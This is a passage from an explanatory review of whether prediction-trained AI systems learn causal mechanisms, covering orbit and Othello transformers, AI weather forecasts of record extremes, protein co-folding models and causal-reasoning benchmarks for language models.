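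More surprisingly, the extended theorem holds for agents that see only part of the environment, or none of it. This is because the theorem's goals refer to the environment's true states and have no time limit. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without noticing, and after its first choice it can act at random until it does. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes, and may fail if speed matters. Nayebi's result on the same problem is closer to practice. It implies that an agent with low enough average regret must remember what distinguishes situations that look alike now but call for opposite, confident predictions. For example, two patients may have the same temperature this morning even though one is recovering and the other is getting worse.

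An agent's world model can also be partial. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent that does well on most tasks in a range must encode a model of the actions it can carry out reliably. A robot arm may need a model of what happens when it picks up a block with nothing on top of it, but the theorem doesn't require it to model actions it can't carry out reliably.

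### What follows for a particular system

The 2024 result partly supports critics of AI. Within its assumptions, a system that lacks even an approximate causal model of whatever affects its results must do badly after some local intervention, however well it did on its test. But the result also undermines the critics' common argument that a system trained only to predict cannot have a causal model. If a system copes with a wide enough range of changes, it has such a model, however its developers trained it. Experiments would have to show whether any trained system copes that widely.

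Neither half of the result gives a failure rate. The intervention that makes a system fail may never happen. Suppose a system decides perfectly except after one kind of change, when its decisions yield 0.5 units less utility than the best ones. If that change affects one decision in ten, the average regret is 0.05. If it affects one in 10,000, the average regret is 0.00005. The theorem applies to both cases because it depends on the worst change, not on how often it occurs.

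Low regret doesn't guarantee low risk either, because regret compares a decision with the best one available. When a child plays with the barometer, the forecaster's accuracy drops sharply, but the regret is zero because no rule based on the needle could do better. A forecaster with a causal model who knew about the child would realise the forecasts were now worthless and could look for another instrument, but couldn't forecast storms any better until they found one.

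## Whether models trained to predict learn the mechanism behind the data

Researchers cannot prove mathematically whether a particular training run produced causal knowledge, so they have to test for it. The clearest tests use a world whose rules the researchers wrote, such as a simulated solar system.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with his law of gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses could not address. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law.

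They simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of planet positions, assigning each coordinate to one of 7,000 numbered bins about 2 million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next entry in a sequence. It had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion entries, or tokens. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, so its errors amounted to less than 0.01% of the variation in the planets' positions.

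To find out what lay behind these predictions, the team built a test that they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the way it fills in whatever its data leave open. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose a mechanism to test for, and list the quantities that make up its state. For orbits these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent a small task in which the right answer depends only on the state. The team labelled 100 examples with a weighted sum of the state's quantities.
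3. Train a copy of the network a little further on those examples (this is fine-tuning), and record its answers on other orbits.
4. Repeat with new tasks. The team used 100.
5. For each pair of orbits, check how closely the network's answers agree across all the tasks. Compare this with a reference model that receives the state directly.

A hundred examples are consistent with many answers, so the probe tests whether the network treats two orbits alike when they are alike under Newton's laws, rather than whether any single answer is right. The network failed this test, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

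The team also asked for the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star and $r$ is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, with each planet's forces scaled so that the largest was 1. The scaling removes the masses from the problem. All the network had to work out was the direction of the sun and the fact that doubling the distance divides the force by four. Its predictions were still poor.

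In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, researchers used a program that searches for simple equations to fit a formula to the network's predicted forces. The program produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three did not include distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when applied to a reference model that had the true state.

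A program that searches for an equation will return one even when the predictions are erratic, so the cosines in these formulas don't describe anything the network computes. The formulas do show that its predictions follow no common law. The reference model also had an advantage because it received the masses. A light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. The solar-system test doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

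### The reply: Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three choices in the design of the experiment.

The first was the bins. A network starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it has to learn from examples that bin 3,501 lies next to bin 3,502. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had learned the layout of the bins poorly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the codes had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network without reliable distances can hardly compute a force that depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

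That caused a second problem, which Vafa's team had also encountered. The network uses each prediction as an input to the next, so small errors grow, and the predicted planet soon fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs.

The third choice was how much of the past the network could see. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

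$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec{r}_t}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the star and $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third adds the star's pull. Two past positions are enough, so the team limited the network to two.

| Past positions visible | Linear readout of the force ($R^2$) | Linear readout of the ellipse's dimensions ($R^2$) |
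|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented Newton's force almost perfectly with two positions, but with a hundred it represented the size and shape of the whole orbit, as Kepler did.

Both networks were trained to predict the next position, and one of them came to represent the force, so training on prediction doesn't rule out learning the mechanism. But it didn't favour that result either. The network that saw more past positions made more accurate long-range forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to a hundred noisy points is steadier than a force computed from two. An engineer choosing on accuracy would have picked that network, which had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force. The designers built the Newtonian network because they already knew that two positions are enough to predict the next.

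Their data were also simpler. Every orbit had one planet, and the star's mass was always the same, whereas it varied tenfold in Vafa's simulations. A window of two positions would not have been enough there, because an unknown mass can't be calculated from two positions.

The difference between the two networks would matter if the star's mass changed. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, for example, a planet in a circular orbit would escape. A network that continues ellipses would keep predicting the circle, at least until it had seen many new positions. A network that computes forces could predict the escape if it were given the new mass and had learned how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would cope better with unfamiliar cases. Their evidence that a network computes forces is that the force can be read from its internal activity, which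 does not prove that the network uses it.

### A board inside the network

Experiments on the board game Othello have gone further, because researchers changed what was inside the network and observed the effects. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer on the move lists of 20 million random legal games, without showing it a board or the rules. Its predicted moves were illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because another version, trained on data that excluded every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

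The team then trained a small second network, a probe, to read the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong on about 1.7% of squares. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so the team also edited the activity until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. On average, the network made 0.12 errors in predicting which moves were legal on that board, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in the training data.

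This is strong evidence that a network trained only to predict can build a usable model of the state behind its data. But *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by interpretability researchers, reports that many of the network's units apply narrow rules about particular squares. The researchers found a large collection of these rules, but no single procedure for flipping discs that works anywhere on the board.

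Vafa and colleagues also ran their probe on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on small sets of labelled games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that organises games by their boards should give the same answer for each order. One score measures whether it does, and another measures whether different boards get different answers. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

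| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 20 million Othello games | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning Othello had therefore not helped this transformer learn new facts about Othello boards, and it had become worse at telling boards apart. The researchers found a likely reason, which is that networks tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves, the only thing training had tested. When they fine-tuned one network to draw the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves correct.

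Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on natural questions, such as which player has more discs, and networks with better probe scores tended to do better. This test matters because random labels are an unusual task, and a network might do badly on them but well on natural questions.

The findings about Othello are compatible because they concern different questions. Editing shows that the network holds information about the squares and uses it to choose moves. It gets that information from narrow rules, and enough of them together can give the right board in almost every game. The fine-tuning results show that the network doesn't necessarily use the board when it learns something else. A collection of narrow rules is reliable where training has exercised each rule. Twenty million games exercise nearly all of them, but few real data sets cover their subject as thoroughly.

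The type of network also matters here. In a simpler test, the hidden state was a walker's position on a line with five places. Every network predicted legal steps 100% of the time. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the two measures. A transformer trained on the same data with the same objective scored 0.48 and 0.68.

### Forecasting storms stronger than any in training

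Weather forecasting tests this question outside the laboratory. Physicists know the main equations of the atmosphere, and conventional weather models solve them step by step on a supercomputer. AI weather models learn from past weather, usually the years since 1979 in ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere. They are much faster than conventional models and are now often more accurate on average. Whether they have learned the physics matters most for storms stronger than any in their training data.

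In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose. They removed strong storms from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet, then tested its forecasts of 20 tropical cyclones of category 5, the highest class. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Category 5 corresponded to less than about 970 hectopascals (hPa) in these data, and categories 3 to 5 to less than about 988 hPa. They trained five copies of the model on each of five versions of the data.

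| Training data, 1979–2015 | Forecasts of category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Categories 3–5 removed worldwide (also about a quarter of the data) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Categories 3–5 removed in the western Pacific only | Much better there than with worldwide removal |
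| Categories 3–5 removed in the North Atlantic only | Much better there than with worldwide removal |

The second row rules out a lack of data as the explanation. In the third row, predicted storm strength levelled off close to that of the strongest storms left in the training data. When a forecast started from a stronger storm, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate category 3 storm and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

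An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The model trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones, and even the paths of the category 5 storms. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds were not unusual.

The last two rows of the table are more encouraging. A model trained without one ocean's strong storms could still forecast intensification there if its training data included strong storms from other oceans. In the western Pacific, it matched the fully trained model on 3 of 13 storms. But the training data had to include storms of the same kind. The data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms from higher latitudes with equally low pressure. These didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from a different process and their winds relate differently to their pressure.

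Sun and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Away from the surface, the inward push of pressure in a cyclone nearly balances the forces that come from the air's rotation. ERA5's storms kept this balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The fully trained model departed from it about as much as the one trained without strong storms. The fully trained model could therefore forecast category 5 storms fairly well without reproducing one of the main relationships that hold them together.

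AI weather models respond sensibly to some changes they were not trained on. The cyclone study cites experiments in which Hakim and Masanam disturbed the atmosphere in one small region, in patterns unlike anything in the training data, and an AI model predicted the response realistically. Those disturbances were not extreme, so a model may have learned how a disturbance spreads without having learned how strong a cyclone can become.

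### A flood in Dubai

In April 2024, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100-kilometre-wide square around Dubai. The highest such total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm, while a third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm. A conventional physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

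In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) consider two ways an AI model could have forecast the Dubai flood. It could have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or applied what it had learned from equally heavy storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. To find out which, they fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. The model then forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for the flood, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

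This shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on rain in other places. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because capping the rainfall hid the heavy storms but also taught the model that rain stops increasing at 30 mm, however much moisture arrives. Even a model that fit those data perfectly would learn this false rule. The cyclone experiment is a cleaner test because it removed strong storms and left the rest of the data unchanged.

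GraphCast also underestimated storms within the range of its training data. For five storms that produced more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, it forecast between 30 and 60 mm, though it had trained on similar storms with up to 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, and a forecast that blurs a small area of intense rain underestimates its peak. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose to 44 mm one day ahead, when there was less time for blurring, so the storm's rarity can't have been the only problem.

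### Records and the choice of forecast

One flood isn't enough to judge how well AI models forecast unprecedented weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It tested them on every case in 2020 in which a point on land broke its heat, cold or wind record for that calendar month, based on data from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places on the same day.

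Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES was better at predicting record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

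*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this gap comes from comparing two different kinds of forecast. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and tomorrow will be either 36°C or 42°C with equal probability. The best forecast by that measure is 39°C, which is below the record, even if the model has correctly found a 50% chance of breaking it. HRES simulates one possible future, so it would forecast either 36°C or 42°C. Comparing the forecasts only on days when the record was broken therefore favours HRES.

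Zhang's team knew about this selection problem and also used tests that count false alarms, and HRES still did better. But even with those tests, an average forecast does not give a full set of probabilities. Newer AI models produce a range of possible outcomes, as weather services do. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's 50 physics-based simulations on heat over land in 2022.

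| Forecast, 3 days ahead unless stated | Improvement over the physics-based forecast on heat records (Brier score) | Records hotter than every simulated future (12 hours to 5 days ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When London broke its heat record in July 2022, the temperature was higher than in any of the 50 physics-based simulations made 12 hours earlier, while the AI models assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

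The result depends partly on which weather data the forecasts are compared with. Only 51% of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in the European Centre's operational analysis, and only 40% of those in the analysis were also records in ERA5. The AI models lost much of their lead when compared with ERA5, and the physics-based forecast was better on records at some hours. The AI models were ahead again, by 7% to 19%, when the forecasts were compared with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations.

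This contradicts the general claim that AI models do worse than physics-based simulations on record heat, at least for 2022. It doesn't show that AI models can extrapolate, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge. A record temperature for London is ordinary on a summer day in Baghdad, so the models may have used what they learned from hotter places. The comparison also suggests that a model with the right mechanism doesn't necessarily give the better forecast. The physics-based simulations contained the equations of the atmosphere but still missed about two-fifths of the records entirely, and a simple correction based on past errors removed most of those misses.

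### Newer cyclone models

The results for cyclones have changed too. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 178 cyclones. WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's location better than the European Centre's simulations for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. It still made peak winds too weak, but its storms had roughly the right structure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the European Centre's analysis.

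The weak winds came at least partly from the training data. A grid with points about 28 kilometres apart can't show a cyclone's strongest winds, so a model that copies the grid perfectly will also underestimate them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) added measurements from nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data. The resulting model, WeatherNext Cyclones, predicted storm positions five days ahead with an average error of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European Centre's simulations. It also forecast wind strength better than HAFS, a detailed American physics-based model built for cyclones. Overall, it gave forecasters about a day or more of extra warning at the same accuracy.

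That is a large practical success, and the older complaint that AI models can't forecast a cyclone's strength is now out of date. But WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on the most violent storms on record, so its accuracy doesn't show how well it would forecast a more violent one. The removal experiment remains the most direct evidence on that question, but it used an older model.

AI weather models can also predict a storm poorly because it behaves in a rare way, even if its intensity sets no record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but worse than them for storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

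### Drugs in a pocket that no longer exists

Chemists can easily edit a protein's amino acid sequence to see whether a model's prediction changes correctly, whereas nobody can remove the moisture from a real storm to test a forecast in the same way. Models such as AlphaFold 3 take a protein's sequence and a small molecule, called a ligand, and predict the shape of the two together. Drug designers want to know where the ligand will sit, and AlphaFold 3 places about three-quarters of ligands correctly on a common test.

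Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, tested whether four co-folding models respond to the forces that hold a ligand in place. They used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, in a well-known pocket. In one test they replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that attract ATP. In another they replaced them with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. A model that had learned the physics should have moved the ATP or shown that it no longer fitted. After the glycine change, all four models still placed the ATP in much the same position. With the pocket blocked, their predictions shifted somewhat but still favoured the original site, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

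The models probably use a shortcut, placing ATP where similar proteins hold it. CDK2 has 298 amino acids, and changing those around the pocket leaves most of the sequence intact, so it still resembles hundreds of related proteins in the training data that hold ATP in the same position. This resemblance predicts ATP's position very well in natural proteins, because evolution tends to preserve the pocket along with the rest of the protein.

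The test has limits. Proteins altered this heavily are unlike anything a drug designer would normally study, and the researchers judged the predictions by chemical principles without making the proteins in a laboratory. The models also have to place the ligand somewhere, even if it wouldn't bind. But evidence from natural proteins supports the same conclusion. Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 2,600 structures published after the models' training data ended, and found that accuracy fell sharply as the pocket and ligand became less similar to those in training. New drug targets often have few close relatives in the training data.

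## Language models: causal questions, experiments and unfamiliar tasks

Weather and protein models learn from measurements, which rarely record what anybody changed. Language models learn mostly from text, which often describes what people changed and what happened next. Suppose an article reports that doctors gave a drug to 500 randomly chosen patients and 60% recovered. A model that learns to predict "60%" after that description has learned an estimate of $P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{drug}))$, although it has only observed text. Textbooks also explain mechanisms, such as how the drug blocks an enzyme.

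The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't cover such reports. But text helps only with systems that people have studied and written about, and some of what they write is wrong.

Language models that work as agents can get causal information from experiments as well as from text. An agent connected to a laboratory or a server can change a setting and see what happens, even if no text describes the system. For example, it could move a barometer's needle and check whether the weather changes. But if an agent has only the records of an unfamiliar instrument and can't adjust it, the theorem applies to it as to any other forecaster.

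### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued that language models "may talk causality but are not causal". On this view, a model that answers that smoking causes cancer is repeating what people have written. Most doctors also learned about smoking from other people's reports, so learning this way isn't a fault in itself. The objection matters for risk because it implies that such a model should do well on familiar causes and badly on a system that nobody has described.

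*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reviews early tests, which gave mixed results. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models often reported causal links between events that were not causally linked. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but seldom mention that two events are unrelated. In the same year, Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT models beat earlier methods on counterfactual questions, but the questions were simple, each giving a single premise and asking what would have happened without it.

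In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote three multiple-choice causal questions about each of 4,145 short passages. The first asked what caused an event, the second what a new action would lead to, and the third what would have happened if something had been different. To make memorised facts less useful, they kept only causes and effects that three leading models did not recognise as such without the passage. GPT-5 answered 93% of the first kind correctly, 82% of the second and 72% of the third. Some of the drop may come from disagreement over what a passage implies, because another language model wrote the expected answers to the harder questions, though people then checked them.

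### A test that models can pass without causal reasoning

CLADDER, a program that Jin and colleagues released in 2023, seemed to solve the problem of memorised answers by generating new yes-or-no questions from causal diagrams and probabilities. The first models tested on it scored slightly above chance, and current ones regularly score over 90%.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that this rise is weak evidence of causal reasoning. Many CLADDER questions give $P(Y=1 \mid X=0)$ and $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$, then ask whether $do(X=1)$ would make $Y=1$ more likely. Comparing the two probabilities gives the right answer almost every time, but it confuses observation with intervention, like expecting a storm after pushing a barometer's needle down. A model could make this mistake on every one of these questions and still get nearly full marks.

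Clarke's team trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions, and it scored 87%. They also removed information needed to calculate the correct answers. Without the background conditions and the causal diagram, five leading models scored between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points lower. Without some or all of the probabilities, the answers were impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when "hard-working" was changed to "working".

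Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely trained on copies of CLADDER questions and learned patterns in how the questions are generated. Outsiders can't check this because developers don't publish their training data. The experiments show that a high score doesn't require causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models are incapable of it. On CounterBench, a similar test, leading models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the random forest scored 79% without further training, so CounterBench seems to have exploitable patterns too.

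### Repairing a system by experiment

A better test would use systems that no text describes and let the model investigate them. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) presents such a test. In its main part, ACED-REPAIR, the output of a simulated production system has dropped, and an agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. The system might be a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. In each experiment, the agent either records 400 units as they are, or sets some controls and records 400 new units. It can also run code on the results.

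The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses doesn't help. A causal parrot would have no relevant facts to repeat.

In one greenhouse, irrigation ran at 12.1 pulses a day when the best rate was 25.6. This caused a hidden nutrient problem that damaged the leaves and reduced the yield. Three treatments relieved the damage without removing its cause. Soil moisture and leaf canopy temperature correlated with yield only because all three depended on each unit's plant batch, which the agent couldn't see. Correcting the irrigation raised the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

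To grade a recommended fix $a$, the simulator applies it and calculates the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

$$B(a) = \frac{U(a) - U(\text{no change})}{U(\text{best fix}) - U(\text{no change})}$$

Here $U$ is the expected true output, which the agent never sees directly. A fix passes if $B$ is at least 0.9, which in the greenhouse means a yield of about 1,005 grams. For its explanation to pass, the agent must identify the misleading correlates, the direction in which each effective control works, and a signal that marks the hidden cause. Chen and colleagues count a world as accepted only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

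Each world has one of nine causal structures, designed so that a fix chosen from correlations alone would fail. The last three columns show how often each model recommended a fix that worked, whether or not its explanation was right.

| Structure | What makes it hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal that shares a cause with the output looks like the cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
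| Selection | The records leave out some units in a way that distorts the correlations | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate | One control improves the reported output but not the true output | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Both too little and too much fail | 37% | 72% | 61% |
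| Synergy | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Competing causes | Two independent faults each reduce the output | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps some units and harms others, and there is a second fault | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Opus attempted each of 540 worlds once, while the two GPT models attempted a set of 54 worlds three times. Astra's 6% on competing causes is therefore one success in 18 attempts.

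Astra did best of the 12 models, with 43% of worlds accepted. Sol had 32% and Opus 17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with public weights stayed below 4%. Results varied considerably between repeated runs, and Sol's three runs on the same worlds gave 43%, 22% and 31%.

Models did much better when someone else chose the question. In the simplest part of a second test, ACED-QUERY, the agent receives a specific question, such as whether one variable affects another, and has to collect data to answer it. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of these questions right in at least one of the agent designs the researchers tried. Astra's best score was 94%, one question out of 50 short of that mark, in a design that let it write code within a single prompt. Its score fell to 62% in a design that split the work into separate stages. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100% of these questions correctly but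 found a working fix in only 2% of the repair worlds.

### Where the investigations broke down

Chen and colleagues traced how far each investigation got. The table gives the share of worlds in which an agent reached each point in its first run.

| Model | Tested an effective control on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
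|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

Opus often went wrong at the start, either by not isolating an effective control or by moving it the wrong way. The GPT models nearly always found a control that mattered, but then failed to find the right dose or a second control. Across all the models, agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they had more trouble choosing experiments than recognising a good result.

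When there were two independent causes, agents rarely recommended a fix for both. Repairing one fault partly restores the output, and the simulator does not report that another fault remains. In three of the hidden-subtype worlds, Opus worked out exactly which units to treat but omitted the fix for the second fault each time.

Some failures were due to limited memory. At each step the agent saw only its latest result and its own notes, unless it used code to look up earlier data. Access to the full history raised Astra's acceptance rate from 41% in the first run to 56% but did not change Sol's.

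A simple script fixed 51% of the worlds, almost as many as the best model, Astra, which fixed 53%, though the script had the advantage of keeping all its data. It measured the system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, tested the top three in both directions and then adjusted the dose. Correlations were evidently a good source of candidate causes when experiments could check them. The script's score also means that repairing a world with one fault is weak evidence of sophisticated causal reasoning. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script never repaired one with competing causes or a hidden subtype.

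ACED probably understates what these models can do with a real greenhouse, because it makes their knowledge of greenhouses useless. But it is easier than reality in other ways, because the simulated systems don't change over time and the instruments make no errors.

### Questions that the data cannot answer

An agent often can't experiment at all. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models a written account of a situation, a table of past data and a computer. Some questions could not be answered from the data, and the right response was to say so.

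In one of their cases, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has recorded it. Economists call the subsidy an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation. Instruments can sometimes reveal a causal effect despite a hidden common cause. But here, farmers with impermeable soil never irrigate, however large the subsidy. The records contain nothing about what irrigation would do to their land, so nobody can use them to determine its average effect across all farms.

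Every model could recover the causal diagram from the written account almost perfectly. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data determined an effect when they did not, and models usually made it when an instrument was present. In an exam modelled on real data sets, GPT-6 Astra was right on 96% of the yes-or-no questions and decisions about whether to answer, and in a harder exam it was right on 90%. Some other models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

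The models also tended to overstate their precision. Their 95% intervals missed the true value more than 5% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. On the harder exam, where the data contained only noisy measurements of some important variables, Astra ranked fourth overall because of this weakness.

### Practice on simulated systems

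If models lack practice in causal reasoning, developers can generate exercises for them. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small programs in which each variable depends on others. A computer can run such a program with one variable changed, so every question about an intervention or a counterfactual has a known correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small public model, on its own correct solutions to these questions. The variables in the training programs had meaningless four-letter names.

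| Model | New systems with meaningless names | New systems with medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, a newer model without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

About half of the improvement carried over to the medical systems, so the model had learned more than the quirks of one type of program. But a slightly larger and newer model did better on the medical systems without this training. The trained model received all the equations in every task, so it learned to calculate the consequences of known mechanisms, whereas the ACED agents had trouble finding the mechanisms.

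### Games without instructions

The best evidence that language models can cope with unfamiliar situations comes from a set of small games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent enters a game with no stated rules or goal. The agent has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The games involve no language and require only basic concepts, such as what an object is. Human testers could solve all of them.

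Leading models scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it came out in March 2026. The best result in Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
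| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores on the standard set-up in two posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% score, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score depended on the adapted set-up.

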